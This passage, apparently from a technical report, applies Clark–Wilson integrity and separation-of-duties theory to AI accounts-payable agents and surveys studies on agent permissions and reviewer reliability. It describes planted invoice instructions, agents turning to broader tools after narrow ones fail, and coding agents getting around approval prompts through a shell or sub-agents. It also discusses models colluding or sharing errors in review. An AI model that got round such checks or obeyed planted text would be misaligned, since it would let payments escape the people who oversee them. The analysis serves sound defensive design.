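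Timing can also make the second premise false. The assurance group noted that the model leaves out synchronisation, the coordination of procedures that run at the same time. Two copies of a payment procedure could both find an invoice unpaid and both pay it, even though each would be correct if run alone. The software can prevent this by marking the invoice as "in payment" in one indivisible step before it contacts the bank.

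The third premise depends on the software underneath the procedures. A database administrator can change a supplier's bank account without running any of the procedures. Another working group gave the example of "superzapping", using a mainframe repair utility to alter data directly. The assurance group thought that a weak operating system weakens even strong programs that run on it.

### Agreement with the outside world

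Records can be consistent with each other and still be false. A stock program can confirm that opening stock plus deliveries minus sales equals the recorded balance, but someone has to go to the storeroom to see whether the goods are there. Wilson's working group wanted rule C1 to explicitly require both kinds of check. The second kind often happens outside the computer, as when a bank's auditors ask customers by letter to confirm their balances.

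Such checks are too slow to make before every transaction, so Clark and Wilson rely on separation of duties to keep the records accurate from day to day. Wilson's group distinguished weaker and stronger forms of separation. Two clerks who type in the same invoice will catch each other's typing errors, but both will accept a false bill. The check is stronger when they reach the result in different ways, such as when one reads the invoice and the other counts the goods.

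The working group on auditing added that confidence in a record falls the longer it goes unchecked. It suggested stamping each record with the date of its last check and reporting any that are overdue for another. A payment tool could use that date to hold payments to a supplier whose bank account nobody has confirmed by phone for a year.

Some data can't be checked against anything outside the computer. Clark and Wilson gave the example of weather and election forecasts, which nobody can check until the event. An agent's estimate that a new supplier is "low risk" can't be checked in advance either, so it is a poor basis for releasing money.

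### Records, model output and tools

The Clark–Wilson model translates to agents quite directly. The company's records are constrained items, and the tools that write to them are transformation procedures. Everything the language model produces is unconstrained input, even a correctly formatted tool call, because the language model may have made a mistake or followed a planted instruction. The agent is a user with its own triples, and software outside the language model enforces them.

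*TwinGuard-Lite* (Chu and Islam, 2026) implements part of the Clark–Wilson model for patient records that language-model agents might one day maintain. Its gateway treats model output as untrusted and rejects a proposed update if it lacks an authorised source label, adds a drug that conflicts with one already admitted, or comes from a different patient's data. The source-label check does not cover treatments.

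In tests on intensive-care records with artificial attacks added, the gateway stopped 90.5% of the attacks and rejected 0.033% of the harmless updates. Each trial had about 29,000 updates, of which about 1,090 were malicious. A keyword filter stopped only 16% of the attacks and a detector of unusual text stopped 24%, because most of the malicious updates looked like ordinary ones.

Every attack that got through had forged its source label. When Chu and Islam let attacks from retrieved documents forge the label too, the gateway admitted 92.9% of them. No language model took part, so these figures measure the checks, not an agent's behaviour. They show that it is dangerous to check a claim against a label that the attacker can write. The words "goods received" on an invoice are such a label, so a payment tool should look for the warehouse's own record instead.

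### Two ways to pay a supplier

A company could give its accounts agent the tool send_money(account, amount). The model supplies both arguments, so anyone who can mislead the model can choose who gets the money and how much. The harness might cap the amount, but nothing checks that the payment matches a debt.

The alternative is pay_invoice(invoice_id), where the model supplies only the number of an invoice. The tool's code does the rest:

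1. It finds the invoice, and stops if the invoice is missing, paid or in payment.
2. It confirms that someone other than the agent approved the invoice.
3. It finds the purchase order and the receipt, and stops unless the supplier, quantities and prices match.
4. It takes the bank account from the supplier list and the amount from the invoice.
5. It marks the invoice as in payment, sends the money once, and records the payment in the ledger and the log.

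The payment tool in the original Harrow fraud also took the bank account from the supplier list and required an approval. But it accepted the agent's own approval and did not check for an order or a receipt.

| Attempt | send_money | pay_invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text tells the agent to send $4,800 to a stranger's account | Pays | Has no argument for an account |
| Harrow sends an invoice with no order or receipt | Pays | Stops at the match |
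| The agent pays a real invoice twice | Pays | Stops the second payment |
| A real supplier bills $4,000 when the company owes $3,200 | Pays | Stops at the match |
| Harrow sends an invoice, and a dishonest manager supplies the order and receipt | Pays | Pays |
| A fraudster has changed a real supplier's bank account on file | Pays, if the agent uses the account on file | Pays |

Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, tests an agent by comparing its behaviour with that of a reference agent, which follows the same plan but never obeys instructions in documents. In one example, a user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains the sentence "also pay Mallory £1000" and the agent obeys, it makes two payments. The reference agent never makes two, so the agent fails the test. It also fails if it obeys an instruction to delete Bob's email.

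An agent that obeys "change the payee to Mallory" passes the check because the reference agent takes the payee from the invoice. An attacker who can write the invoice could put Mallory's name in the payee field, so adding an instruction gains them nothing. Dongol thinks a weakness like this lies in the reference and needs fixing there. One fix is to take the account from the supplier list, although this gives attackers more reason to target the list.

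pay_invoice can catch a false invoice only if the records it checks contradict the invoice. Suppose a building manager conspires with Harrow's owner, orders $4,800 of maintenance and falsely confirms that Harrow did the work. The order, receipt and invoice agree, so an honest approver sees nothing wrong. The tool pays, and the books still meet the company's definition of valid. Someone would have to look at the building to discover the fraud.

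An agent that could also create orders and confirm receipts would not need the manager, even if each of its tools was narrow. Rule C3 forbids this combination, so replacing send_money does not remove the need to divide duties.

### Agents with a shell

Many agents have a command shell or a tool that runs any database query. If either can write to the company's records, the agent can add an approval or change a bank account without running a certified procedure. This breaks rule E1, so the third premise of the induction no longer holds.

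An agent may use the broader tool even when nobody is attacking it. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. Six models used a broad tool unnecessarily in over 30% of the tasks. The worst was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, at 64.9%. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet were below 10%.

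Failures made this more likely. The researchers had the narrow tools return temporary faults, such as connection errors. GPT-5.2 began with a broad tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. Prompt instructions did little to help once tools started failing. All these models are older than the best current models, which may behave better.

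The remedy is to make the narrow tool the only route to the records. The server that runs pay_invoice can hold the database password and the bank credentials, while the agent's shell runs on a machine that has neither. The agent can still use the shell for other work, such as converting files. Someone also has to look for other routes to the records, such as a script that contains an old password.

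### The cost of certification

*enclawed* (2026), a security framework for single-user AI assistants, calls the Clark–Wilson model "overengineered for chat-mediated AI", partly because the model expects each application to define its own verification procedures. This is a fair objection for a personal assistant, since nobody has defined what makes an inbox valid. The model fits accounts payable better, because accountants have already worked out which details must match across an order, a receipt and an invoice.

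Certification takes a lot of work. Participants at the workshop heard about LOCK, a secure computer that Honeywell was developing, in which even very simple applications needed large numbers of procedures and data items. Another working group advised that each procedure should have one function and an obvious purpose, and that a manager should never have to grant one privilege in order to confer another. Smaller procedures are easier to check individually, but they create more combinations of permissions to review. The group's reporter warned that checking for conflicts by hand would become overwhelming with hundreds of items, and proposed that the company list the conflicting duties and let the system enforce the list.

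Computers can also help with rule C2. The assurance group asked for a machine-checked proof of the induction, even if only for a trivial system. Dongol has since used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove or refute related integrity properties of C programs. The proof files run to about 9,500 lines. That effort may be worthwhile for a payment tool, but a proof covers only the properties someone has written down.

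The alternative is to rely on the model to make the check. Zhao and Lin tested how well this works by removing one safeguard from each of their simulated company systems, so that a prohibited action would succeed if the agent attempted it. Across 12 models, the agent avoided prohibited actions in between 62.7% of runs (Seed 2.1 Turbo) and 99.1% (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol). Checking a payment against a limit only requires comparing two numbers, and ordinary code does this correctly every time if it reads the current limit. The reviewer also certifies the tool rather than the model, so the company can change models without repeating the certification.

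### Work that narrow tools rule out

A tool that pays only matched invoices cannot pay a deposit before delivery or refund a customer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss of functionality in *The Agent in the Middle*. They built three interfaces through which an agent could use the same web applications, which had 44 known vulnerabilities between them. They designed the interfaces from 50 legitimate workflows, without looking at the vulnerabilities. In each test, a malicious user asked the agent to exploit a vulnerability.

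| What the agent can call | Attacks that still worked | Legitimate workflows supported |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the application's documented operations | 95% | 92% |
| One tool per workflow | 91% | 84% |
| One tool that takes a request in plain language and fills in a fixed form | 39% | 46% |

The third interface blocked the most attacks, but it also lost about half of the useful work. That loss explains only part of its advantage. Of the 17 attacks related to workflows that all three interfaces supported, 16 still worked on the first interface, 15 on the second and 9 on the third. Most of the extra protection in this comparison came from the fixed form, which dropped the harmful input before it reached the application.

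The second interface offered narrow tools, similar to pay_invoice, but stopped only four of the 44 attacks. Nobody had certified the software behind the tools, and the researchers deliberately added no new checks. In one case, a flawed shop application let customers claim a refund without sending the item back. The attacker asked only for the final step, and the agent made the refund possible by looking up the order and starting the return itself. Rule C2 would have required the refund procedure to confirm that the item had arrived.

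A company loses less of an agent's useful work if it restricts only the tools that change records. The accounts agent can still search the ledger freely, compare invoices and draft a request for an unusual payment, such as a deposit. A person can handle each request if deposits are rare, but if they are common, the company can write and certify a pay_deposit tool that checks the signed contract and the amount already paid.

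## Formal rules for who may perform which step

The Clark–Wilson model separates incompatible duties with a fixed list of permissions. This is enough if each clerk or agent has one job, but if they share several jobs, the office also needs rules that depend on what each of them has already done to a particular invoice.

### Static and dynamic separation

Under static separation of duties, nobody may hold two conflicting roles. Under dynamic separation, a party may hold both roles but may not use both on the same item. Suppose an office has two agents and treats entering an invoice and paying it as conflicting duties. Under the static rule, one agent must enter all the invoices and the other must pay them. Under the dynamic rule, either agent may do both jobs, but neither may pay an invoice it entered.

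| Situation | Static separation | Dynamic separation |
|---|---|---|
| A enters every invoice and B pays them all | Allowed | Allowed |
| A enters invoice 1 and pays invoice 2, which B entered | Blocked | Allowed |
| A enters invoice 1 and then pays it | Blocked | Blocked |
| B, the usual payer, is offline, and a person has entered an invoice | The invoice waits for B | A may pay it |

Nash and Poland (1990) argued in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* that real offices rarely follow the static rule. In their example, clerks record invoices, purchasing officers verify them against the goods and the agreed price, and supervisors authorise payment. A purchasing officer with nothing to do will help enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. But an officer never verifies an invoice he or she entered.

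Their object-based rule captures this practice. A user may run a procedure on an item if the user has permission for that type of procedure and has run no other procedure on that item. To enforce the rule, the system gives each invoice a label with one slot for each type of procedure. When someone completes a step, the system enters their name in the slot for that step, and it refuses to let them perform any other step on that invoice. If a later change to the invoice invalidates an earlier check, the system can clear the slot for that check. An agent that raised the amount on an approved invoice would then have to get it approved again.

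Most permission checks test whether a user has a certain right. A separation-of-duties check also tests whether the user has not done something, such as entering the invoice they are about to pay. Ammann and Sandhu (1992) argued in *Implementing Transaction Control Expressions by Checking for Absence of Access Rights* that classical access-control models cannot express this second test. The test also depends on a complete history. If the system loses the record that A entered an invoice, A appears eligible to pay it.

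### Transaction control expressions

The signatures on a paper form record its history, but a database usually keeps a record's history in a separate log. *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems* (Sandhu, 1990) proposed storing the relevant history in the record itself, using a notation Sandhu introduced in 1988. Each record has a transaction control expression that lists the remaining steps and the role that may perform each one. Different people must perform different steps unless the expression says otherwise.

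An invoice above the accounts agent's $5,000 limit might carry this expression:

```
enter • clerk;
3: approve • manager=2, supervisor=1;
pay • clerk;
```

The second line requires three votes. A manager's approval counts as two votes and a supervisor's as one, so a manager and a supervisor can approve the invoice together, and so can three supervisors. Suppose a real supplier bills $14,400. Agents A and B have the clerk role, Dana is a supervisor and Omar is a manager.

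1. A enters the invoice, and the first line becomes "enter • A".
2. Dana approves it. That is one vote, so nobody can pay yet.
3. Dana tries to approve it again, and the system refuses because Dana has already voted.
4. Omar approves it, which brings the total to three and opens the payment step.
5. A tries to pay. A has the right role, but the system refuses because A entered the invoice.
6. B pays.

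The expression has now turned into a complete history:

```
enter • A;
approve • Omar, Dana;
pay • B;
```

The notation can also require the same person to perform two steps. In an example that Ammann and Sandhu repeat from the 1988 paper, the project leader who requests goods must also agree to the final purchase order.

An invoice goes through a few steps and is then archived, but a ledger account or supplier record may last for years and change hundreds of times. The office would run out of staff if each change needed a new person. In Sandhu's solution, long-lived records change only as a side effect of steps on short-lived ones, such as invoices. The long-lived record keeps only a short history of one-off events, such as who created it.

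That short history matters in the Harrow fraud because Harrow's supplier record and its invoice are separate items. A rule that checked only the invoice would let the party that added Harrow as a supplier also approve the invoice. Sandhu gives a similar case in which supervisors must not approve cheques on accounts they created. If the supplier record names its creator, the approval step can refuse that party.

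When programs make the decisions, Sandhu preferred to keep three programs and forbid any one programmer from modifying all of them. Others had argued that one program could perform all three steps, as long as its programmer did not run it. Sandhu's reasoning also applies to agents, because if one engineer can rewrite the instructions of both A and B, their separate names on an invoice give no protection against that engineer.

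### Staff shortages and untrusted clerks

Dynamic separation can still hold up work. If a supervisor enters an invoice during a busy period and is then the only person present with the authority to approve it, the rule blocks the approval. Nash and Poland expected staff to get around such a rule, for example by borrowing passwords. They proposed that a second authorised user rerun the entry step without changing any data. That user's name replaces the supervisor's on the entry step, and the supervisor may then approve the invoice. They compared this to crossing out a signature on a document so that someone else can sign and take over the responsibility.

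A second user's signature is a control only if that user reads the invoice. A clerk who signs for a false entry may be held responsible for it later. That risk doesn't deter an agent, which could re-sign anything it receives, so it would be safer to have the agent enter the invoice again from the original document and let the system compare the two entries.

Nash and Poland also described a product that broke the Clark–Wilson rules but satisfied auditors. The RGL250 was a handheld device that produced authentication codes for payment instructions between bank branches. Clerks typed in the instructions without logging in, contrary to rule E3. One officer from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team then had to log in and approve the details. Each day, managers activated only one or two officers from each team, which made collusion harder. Several thousand of these devices were in use.

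An agent could replace the clerk in this arrangement, because nobody needs to trust whoever enters a payment if two identified people check it before the money moves.

### Variants of the rule

Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, classified the existing versions of separation of duties and added a history-based one. The table applies these versions to an office where the whole task is to enter, approve and pay an invoice.

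| Variant | Rule | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody belongs to two conflicting roles | Enter invoices or pay them, but never both |
| Simple dynamic | Nobody uses two conflicting roles at the same time | Enter an invoice, switch roles and pay it |
| Object-based | Nobody acts twice on the same item | Enter one invoice and pay another, but not correct its own typing error |
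| Operational | Nobody's roles together include every action in the task | Enter and pay the same invoice, if it has no power to approve any |
| History-based | Nobody performs every action in the task on the same item or group of items | Enter and pay one invoice that someone else approved, and approve others |

Simple dynamic separation is the weakest of these, although the US standard for role-based access control calls it dynamic separation of duty. In *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, Li, Tripunitara and Bizri (2007) pointed out that a user can do half the task in one session, log out, and do the other half in the next. They argued that the rule serves least privilege rather than separation of duty, since it limits what a user can do within one session. The rule would hardly slow down an agent, which can start a new session in moments.

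The operational and history-based rules forbid one party from performing every step, but they allow an agent to both record a payment and send it. An office that wants to prevent this has to name the two actions as a conflicting pair. *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control* (Crampton, 2003) provides a short notation for such constraints. For example, (U, {enter, pay}, h) means that no user in the set U may ever perform both actions on the same invoice. The h stands for "historical", and Crampton uses s for static constraints and d for dynamic ones.

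### The Chinese Wall rule

A record of past actions can also protect confidential information. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, Brewer and Nash (1989) formalised a rule for analysts in financial firms, who must not advise a company if they have inside information about its competitor. Each file belongs to a company, and competing companies share a conflict class. A user may open a file only if every file they have already opened belongs to the same company or to a different conflict class.

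Suppose an accounting firm uses agents to process invoices for a bank and two rival oil companies. A new agent may start with any of them. Once it has opened one oil company's files, it can still work for the bank but not for the other oil company. A fixed list of permissions cannot express this rule, because it would have to either exclude one oil company in advance or allow both.

The firm needs at least as many agents as there are companies in the largest conflict class, and may need more because the agents choose freely which companies to serve. Brewer and Nash give the example of five users who each work for a different carmaker but all choose the same oil company, which leaves nobody to serve its rival.

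Limits on reading are not enough, because one agent could copy the first oil company's figures into the bank's files, where an agent working for the second oil company could read them. Brewer and Nash therefore let a user write to a company's files only if the user cannot read another company's confidential data. An agent that had read confidential data from two clients could not write to either client's files. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) called this rule very restrictive and proposed building more walls instead.

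Brewer and Nash also warned that the rule must apply to the human user. If it applied to each program separately, a user could open two competitors' files through different programs. A person with two agents could do the same if the rule applied to each agent separately.

### Requiring at least k parties

All these rules restrict individuals, but the purpose is usually that nobody can complete a sensitive task without help. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri stated this aim directly. Suppose a task needs the permissions p₁ to pₙ, and the company wants at least k users to take part, where 1 < k ≤ n. Then no k − 1 users may hold all n permissions between them. Equivalently, for every group of users G:

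if the permissions of G include {p₁, …, pₙ}, then |G| ≥ k.

In one example, a company requires at least three people to share the task of ordering goods, recording the invoice, confirming delivery and paying. Alice works in the warehouse and in finance, so she can confirm delivery and pay. Bob works in accounting and quality control, so he can record invoices and order goods. Together they can complete the task without a third person, so these role assignments violate the requirement.

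The company could forbid anyone from holding more than one of the warehouse, accounting and finance roles. Delivery, invoice and payment would then need three different people. Two more rules could forbid anyone with the finance role from holding either of the two roles that can place orders, so nobody could both order and pay.

These rules work only while each role keeps the same permissions. If an administrator later lets the finance role place orders, everyone's roles still comply with the rules, but any finance clerk can both order goods and pay for them. *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* (Kuhn, 1997) describes a similar problem, in which a user barred from a role gets its permissions through two other roles.

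Checking the outcome is therefore safer than checking the roles, but it can take much more computation. A program can check roles one user at a time, but it has to consider groups of users to check the outcome. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri proved that checking the outcome is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Determining whether a set of role rules guarantees the outcome is equally hard, even if each rule separates only two roles and the task needs only two people.

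The direct check is still practical when k is small. For k = 2, the program only has to check whether any one user has all the permissions. For k = 3 and 200 users, it has to examine 19,900 pairs. An accounts office could run that check every time someone's permissions change.

Even this check can miss a violation that happens over time. Suppose Bob orders goods, loses his permission to order, and then gains permission to pay. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri suggest clearing unfinished tasks before revoking a permission, or keeping a history for those tasks. Companies that give an agent each permission only while it needs it would routinely create this situation, so they also need the history. *AuthorityLens* (2026) starts from an outcome and looks for the smallest groups that can bring it about in an actual agent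 system.

### When nobody is left to finish the task

Rules can also block legitimate work. The workflow satisfiability problem is the problem of determining whether the available parties can complete every step of a task without breaking a rule. If they cannot, the result amounts to a denial of service, according to *Results in Workflow Resiliency* (2018).

Suppose three different parties must enter, approve and pay an invoice.

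| Step | Who may perform it |
|---|---|
| Enter | Agent A or Bea |
| Approve | Bea or Carl |
| Pay | Carl |

The only assignment that works is for A to enter the invoice, Bea to approve it and Carl to pay it. If Bea enters it, only Carl can approve it, and then nobody can pay it. The same happens if A enters it and Carl approves it. The rules permit each of these steps because they depend only on what has already happened. To avoid the deadlock, the system has to check before each step that the remaining parties can still finish.

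Once a task is stuck, an administrator can grant someone an extra permission, which breaks the policy, or cancel the task, which interrupts the business. *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* (Dos Santos and Ranise, 2017) describes this as a conflict between compliance and continuity. An agent may try to work around the problem itself. In tests by Yang, Bu and colleagues, some models turned to broader tools when the narrow ones failed.

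Wang and Li (2007) proved in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* that the satisfiability problem is NP-complete, so again no known method is fast in every case. This is true even if the only rules require different users for certain pairs of steps, because the problem then contains graph colouring, in which neighbouring points on a graph must have different colours. The steps are the points and the users are the colours.

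That proof relies on cases with far more steps than users, which are rare in an office. For rules that only require different users for certain steps, Wang and Li's method takes time proportional to at most kᵏ⁺¹ × n, where k is the number of steps and n is the size of the whole problem, including the staff list. With three steps, the first factor is 81, and a problem twice as large takes about twice as long. With ten steps, the upper limit on that factor is 100 billion, but many real cases should be much easier.

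Rules about other relationships, such as "no conflict of interest", make the problem harder. Trying every assignment then takes time proportional to k × nᵏ⁺¹, and Wang and Li's results suggest that no method can make the rapid growth in running time depend on the number of steps alone.

They also asked whether a task can still be completed when some users are absent. In the most demanding version, up to t users may be absent at each step, and the absent users may change between steps. They modeled this as a game in which an opponent removes users before each move, and showed that deciding whether the task can always be completed is PSPACE-complete, which is thought to be harder still. In the example above, Carl's absence alone would stop every payment.

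### Agents created on demand

Wang and Li's method relies on the fact that a step in a k-step task can never cause a deadlock if k or more users may perform it, because the other steps occupy at most k − 1 of them. A company that can create agents on demand could authorise k agents for every step, so the task would never deadlock if the rules only required different users.

The rules would also provide very little protection. One person could start three agents, have them enter, approve and pay Harrow's invoice, and satisfy static separation, dynamic separation and a three-party requirement while controlling every step. Counting user accounts has been a more reasonable approximation for human staff because businesses cannot create new employees so easily.

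Simon and Zurko wanted systems to group all the accounts that belong to one person, so that the rules separate duties between people, not just accounts. The equivalent for agents is to group them by controller, meaning whoever can start them or write their instructions. Wang and Li similarly point out that relatives are more likely to collude than strangers, so a rule that only requires two different users may not be enough.

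A rule that requires different controllers does not necessarily make the satisfiability problem harder. If all the rules are of this kind, a program can treat all the agents under one controller as a single user and apply the same method. But controllers are scarce, so deadlocks can still occur. If one IT team controls all the company's agents, a task that needs three controllers needs two from outside that team.

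The company also has to control how agents create other agents. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness in which an agent can grant permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself, so it can't directly expand its own permissions. But if it also writes the new agents' instructions, it and the new agents should count as one party.

Ammann and Sandhu explain that when users can create new users and objects without limit, the system has no fixed size, and there may be no method that can always determine whether someone could eventually gain a particular permission. A check of existing agents may therefore not hold for agents created later. One remedy is to count every new agent as the same party as its creator and give it no permission that its creator lacks. New agents then cannot help a group of fewer than k parties finish the task.

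## When a second agent or a person is a real check

A second agent or person is a real check only if the first agent can't finish the task without the second party's approval, and if the second party notices some of the first agent's mistakes. Two agents can make the same mistakes even if they have different controllers.

### Who can bring about an outcome

The k-party requirement sets how many parties a task should need. The September 2026 framework *AuthorityLens* measures how many it actually needs in a working agent system, including through any routes around the official procedure. It starts with a list of outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder, and finds the groups of principals that can cause each one. A principal is a person, agent or program that holds permissions and to which the system attributes actions. A group is a minimal sufficient coalition if its members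 can cause the outcome together but could not if any one of them were removed.

Suppose the list has n outcomes, of which r are within the system's reach. Let m(x) be the size of the smallest coalition for outcome x, and d(p, x) the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes principal p. The framework then defines three measures:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| System authority | r / n | The share of outcomes that the system can bring about |
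| Authority separation | (1/r) Σ m(x), over the r outcomes within reach | The average number of principals that an outcome needs |
| Principal authority | (1/n) Σ 1/d(p, x), over all n outcomes | How much p can do, with less credit when p needs partners |

In the last formula, an outcome counts as zero if p belongs to no minimal coalition for it. The smallest coalition in any state that the settings allow determines the result, even if that state is brief.

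The paper illustrates this with a bank where a case handler wants to get compensation into a client's account, which is the only outcome listed.

| What the case handler can do | Minimal coalitions | System authority | Authority separation | Case handler's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing with payments | None | 0 | Undefined | 0 |
| Pay directly | {case handler} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Request a payment that a reviewer must approve | {case handler, reviewer} | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

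They then tested 13 configurations of three coding agents against 599 outcomes. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode.

| Configuration | Outcomes within reach | Average principals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, either approval mode | 597 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 1.000 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 552 | 1.857 |
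| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 552 | 2.837 |

In Codex's approval modes, 279 of the 597 outcomes need two principals, the agent and either the user or a reviewing model, depending on the mode. Full Access mode adds only two outcomes, but it lets the agent bring about every outcome alone.

OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the agent's ordinary editing tool. The agent can still edit files through the shell or start another agent that edits them, so one party can reach the same 537 outcomes. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, which cuts the number of reachable outcomes from 552 to 76.

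An approval prompt can also fail to appear for an action it is meant to cover. Codex sends certain deletion commands for review, but the agent could start a permitted shell and type the same command there, where Codex did not check it. The agent could then delete files inside the project folder without anyone's approval. The sandbox, which limits what any program the agent starts can touch, still blocked deletions outside that folder. OpenCode had a similar gap and no sandbox.

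These measures show which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are, and they weight trivial and disastrous outcomes equally. If the researchers missed a route, an outcome may need fewer principals than they reported. The measures also count every reviewer as a separate principal, no matter how careless it is or how similar to the agent it reviews.

### Replication and separation

Adding an agent can have two opposite effects. Replication gives the new agent a power that the first agent already has, while separation prevents the first agent from acting without the new one.

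Principal authority scores distinguish a second agent from a person as a check. In Codex's approval mode with a human reviewer, the main agent can bring about 318 outcomes alone and 279 with the user, so it scores (318 + 279/2) / 599 = 0.764. Any agent it starts inherits its permissions and also scores 0.764, and starting one doesn't change the main agent's score. OpenCode's Explore agent, whose job is to look through code, scores 0.896, the same as OpenCode's main agent.

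Separating duties lowers the first agent's score. In Gemini CLI's Yolo mode, which asks the user to confirm only seven outcomes, the agent scores 0.916. With model review turned on, its score fell to 0.468, and the reviewer scored 0.450.

If an accounts office adds a second agent with all four tools to clear a backlog, either agent can pay Harrow on its own. Suppose planted text fools each agent 10% of the time, independently. An attacker then succeeds 19% of the time if fooling either agent is enough, but only 1% of the time if both must be fooled.

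### The arithmetic of a second check

The 1% figure depends on independence. Suppose two reviewers must both approve an action, and they miss bad actions at rates q₁ and q₂. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same actions. Then

P(both miss) = q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)).

The first term is the rate for independent reviewers, and the second is the extra risk from shared mistakes. If both reviewers miss at the same rate q, the formula becomes q² + ρq(1 − q). For two reviewers that each miss 10% of bad actions:

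| Correlation | Calculation | Bad actions that pass both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 + 0 × 0.09 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0.01 + 1 × 0.09 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer still stops nearly half of what the first one misses, but an office that assumed independence would underestimate its risk more than fivefold. The average can also understate the risk from an attacker, who can look for invoices that fool both reviewers and send only those. Models might also collude to defeat a check, as employees can, and deliberately miss the same invoices.

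### How often models make the same mistakes

Current models make many of the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

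Using a second model from another company made little difference. The average correlation was 0.42 for leading models from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. If the 0.56 correlation applied to payment reviews, two reviewers that each miss 8% of bad payments would both miss the same 4.8%, compared with 0.64% if they were independent. This only illustrates the size of the effect, because judging responses is a different task from spotting fraud.

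Different models' errors tend to become more correlated as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched a third of the time. Matching errors were more common between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

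Human experts share mistakes too. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs from separate human teams often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same problem with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. Using different models therefore helped, but it did not make the failures independent.

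Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula for how many independent votes a panel of k judges is worth, given the average correlation ρ between their errors:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Kohli's nine models came from seven families and had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the errors are debatable. A test on a different task with clearer answers still gave 2.0 independent votes.

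The rule for combining votes also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. If a payment office lets any reviewer block a payment, one correct reviewer can stop a bad payment, but the office also has to deal with every reviewer's false alarms.

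### A different context, model or source

The easiest way to make a second review differ from the first is to start a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, up to GPT-5, to rate code and computer actions. The models judged an action more leniently when it appeared as their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a planted instruction if the code appeared as its own turn. In another, the chance that a model rated a correct piece of code above a faulty one fell from 99% to 89%. Simply telling the model that it had written the code had little effect.

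The benefit of a fresh conversation is less clear for ordinary errors. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, and scored reviews on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are correct. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, which was not significantly better than the 27.1% for a single review in the original session. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%.

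*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested models from other companies as reviewers of the same material. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one of those reviews with one by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the other models, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer instead of a different one. A weaker model from another company was no better than the original. These are small experiments by one researcher, and some of the records could not be checked against the models' raw output.

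A very different model can still be useful if it can block an action. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones, though the small models were wrong about 34% of the time. By the formula above, if a leading model misses 8% of bad payments and a small one misses 34%, 3.6% would get past both, compared with 4.8% for two leading models. But the small model might also block a third of the honest payments, which few offices would accept.

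A reviewer that can rewrite the work can also make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's programs by 18.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own. But Claude's programs got significantly worse when GPT-5.5 reviewed them. In accounts payable, a reviewer that edits an invoice becomes one of its authors, so it is safer to let the reviewer only approve or reject invoices.

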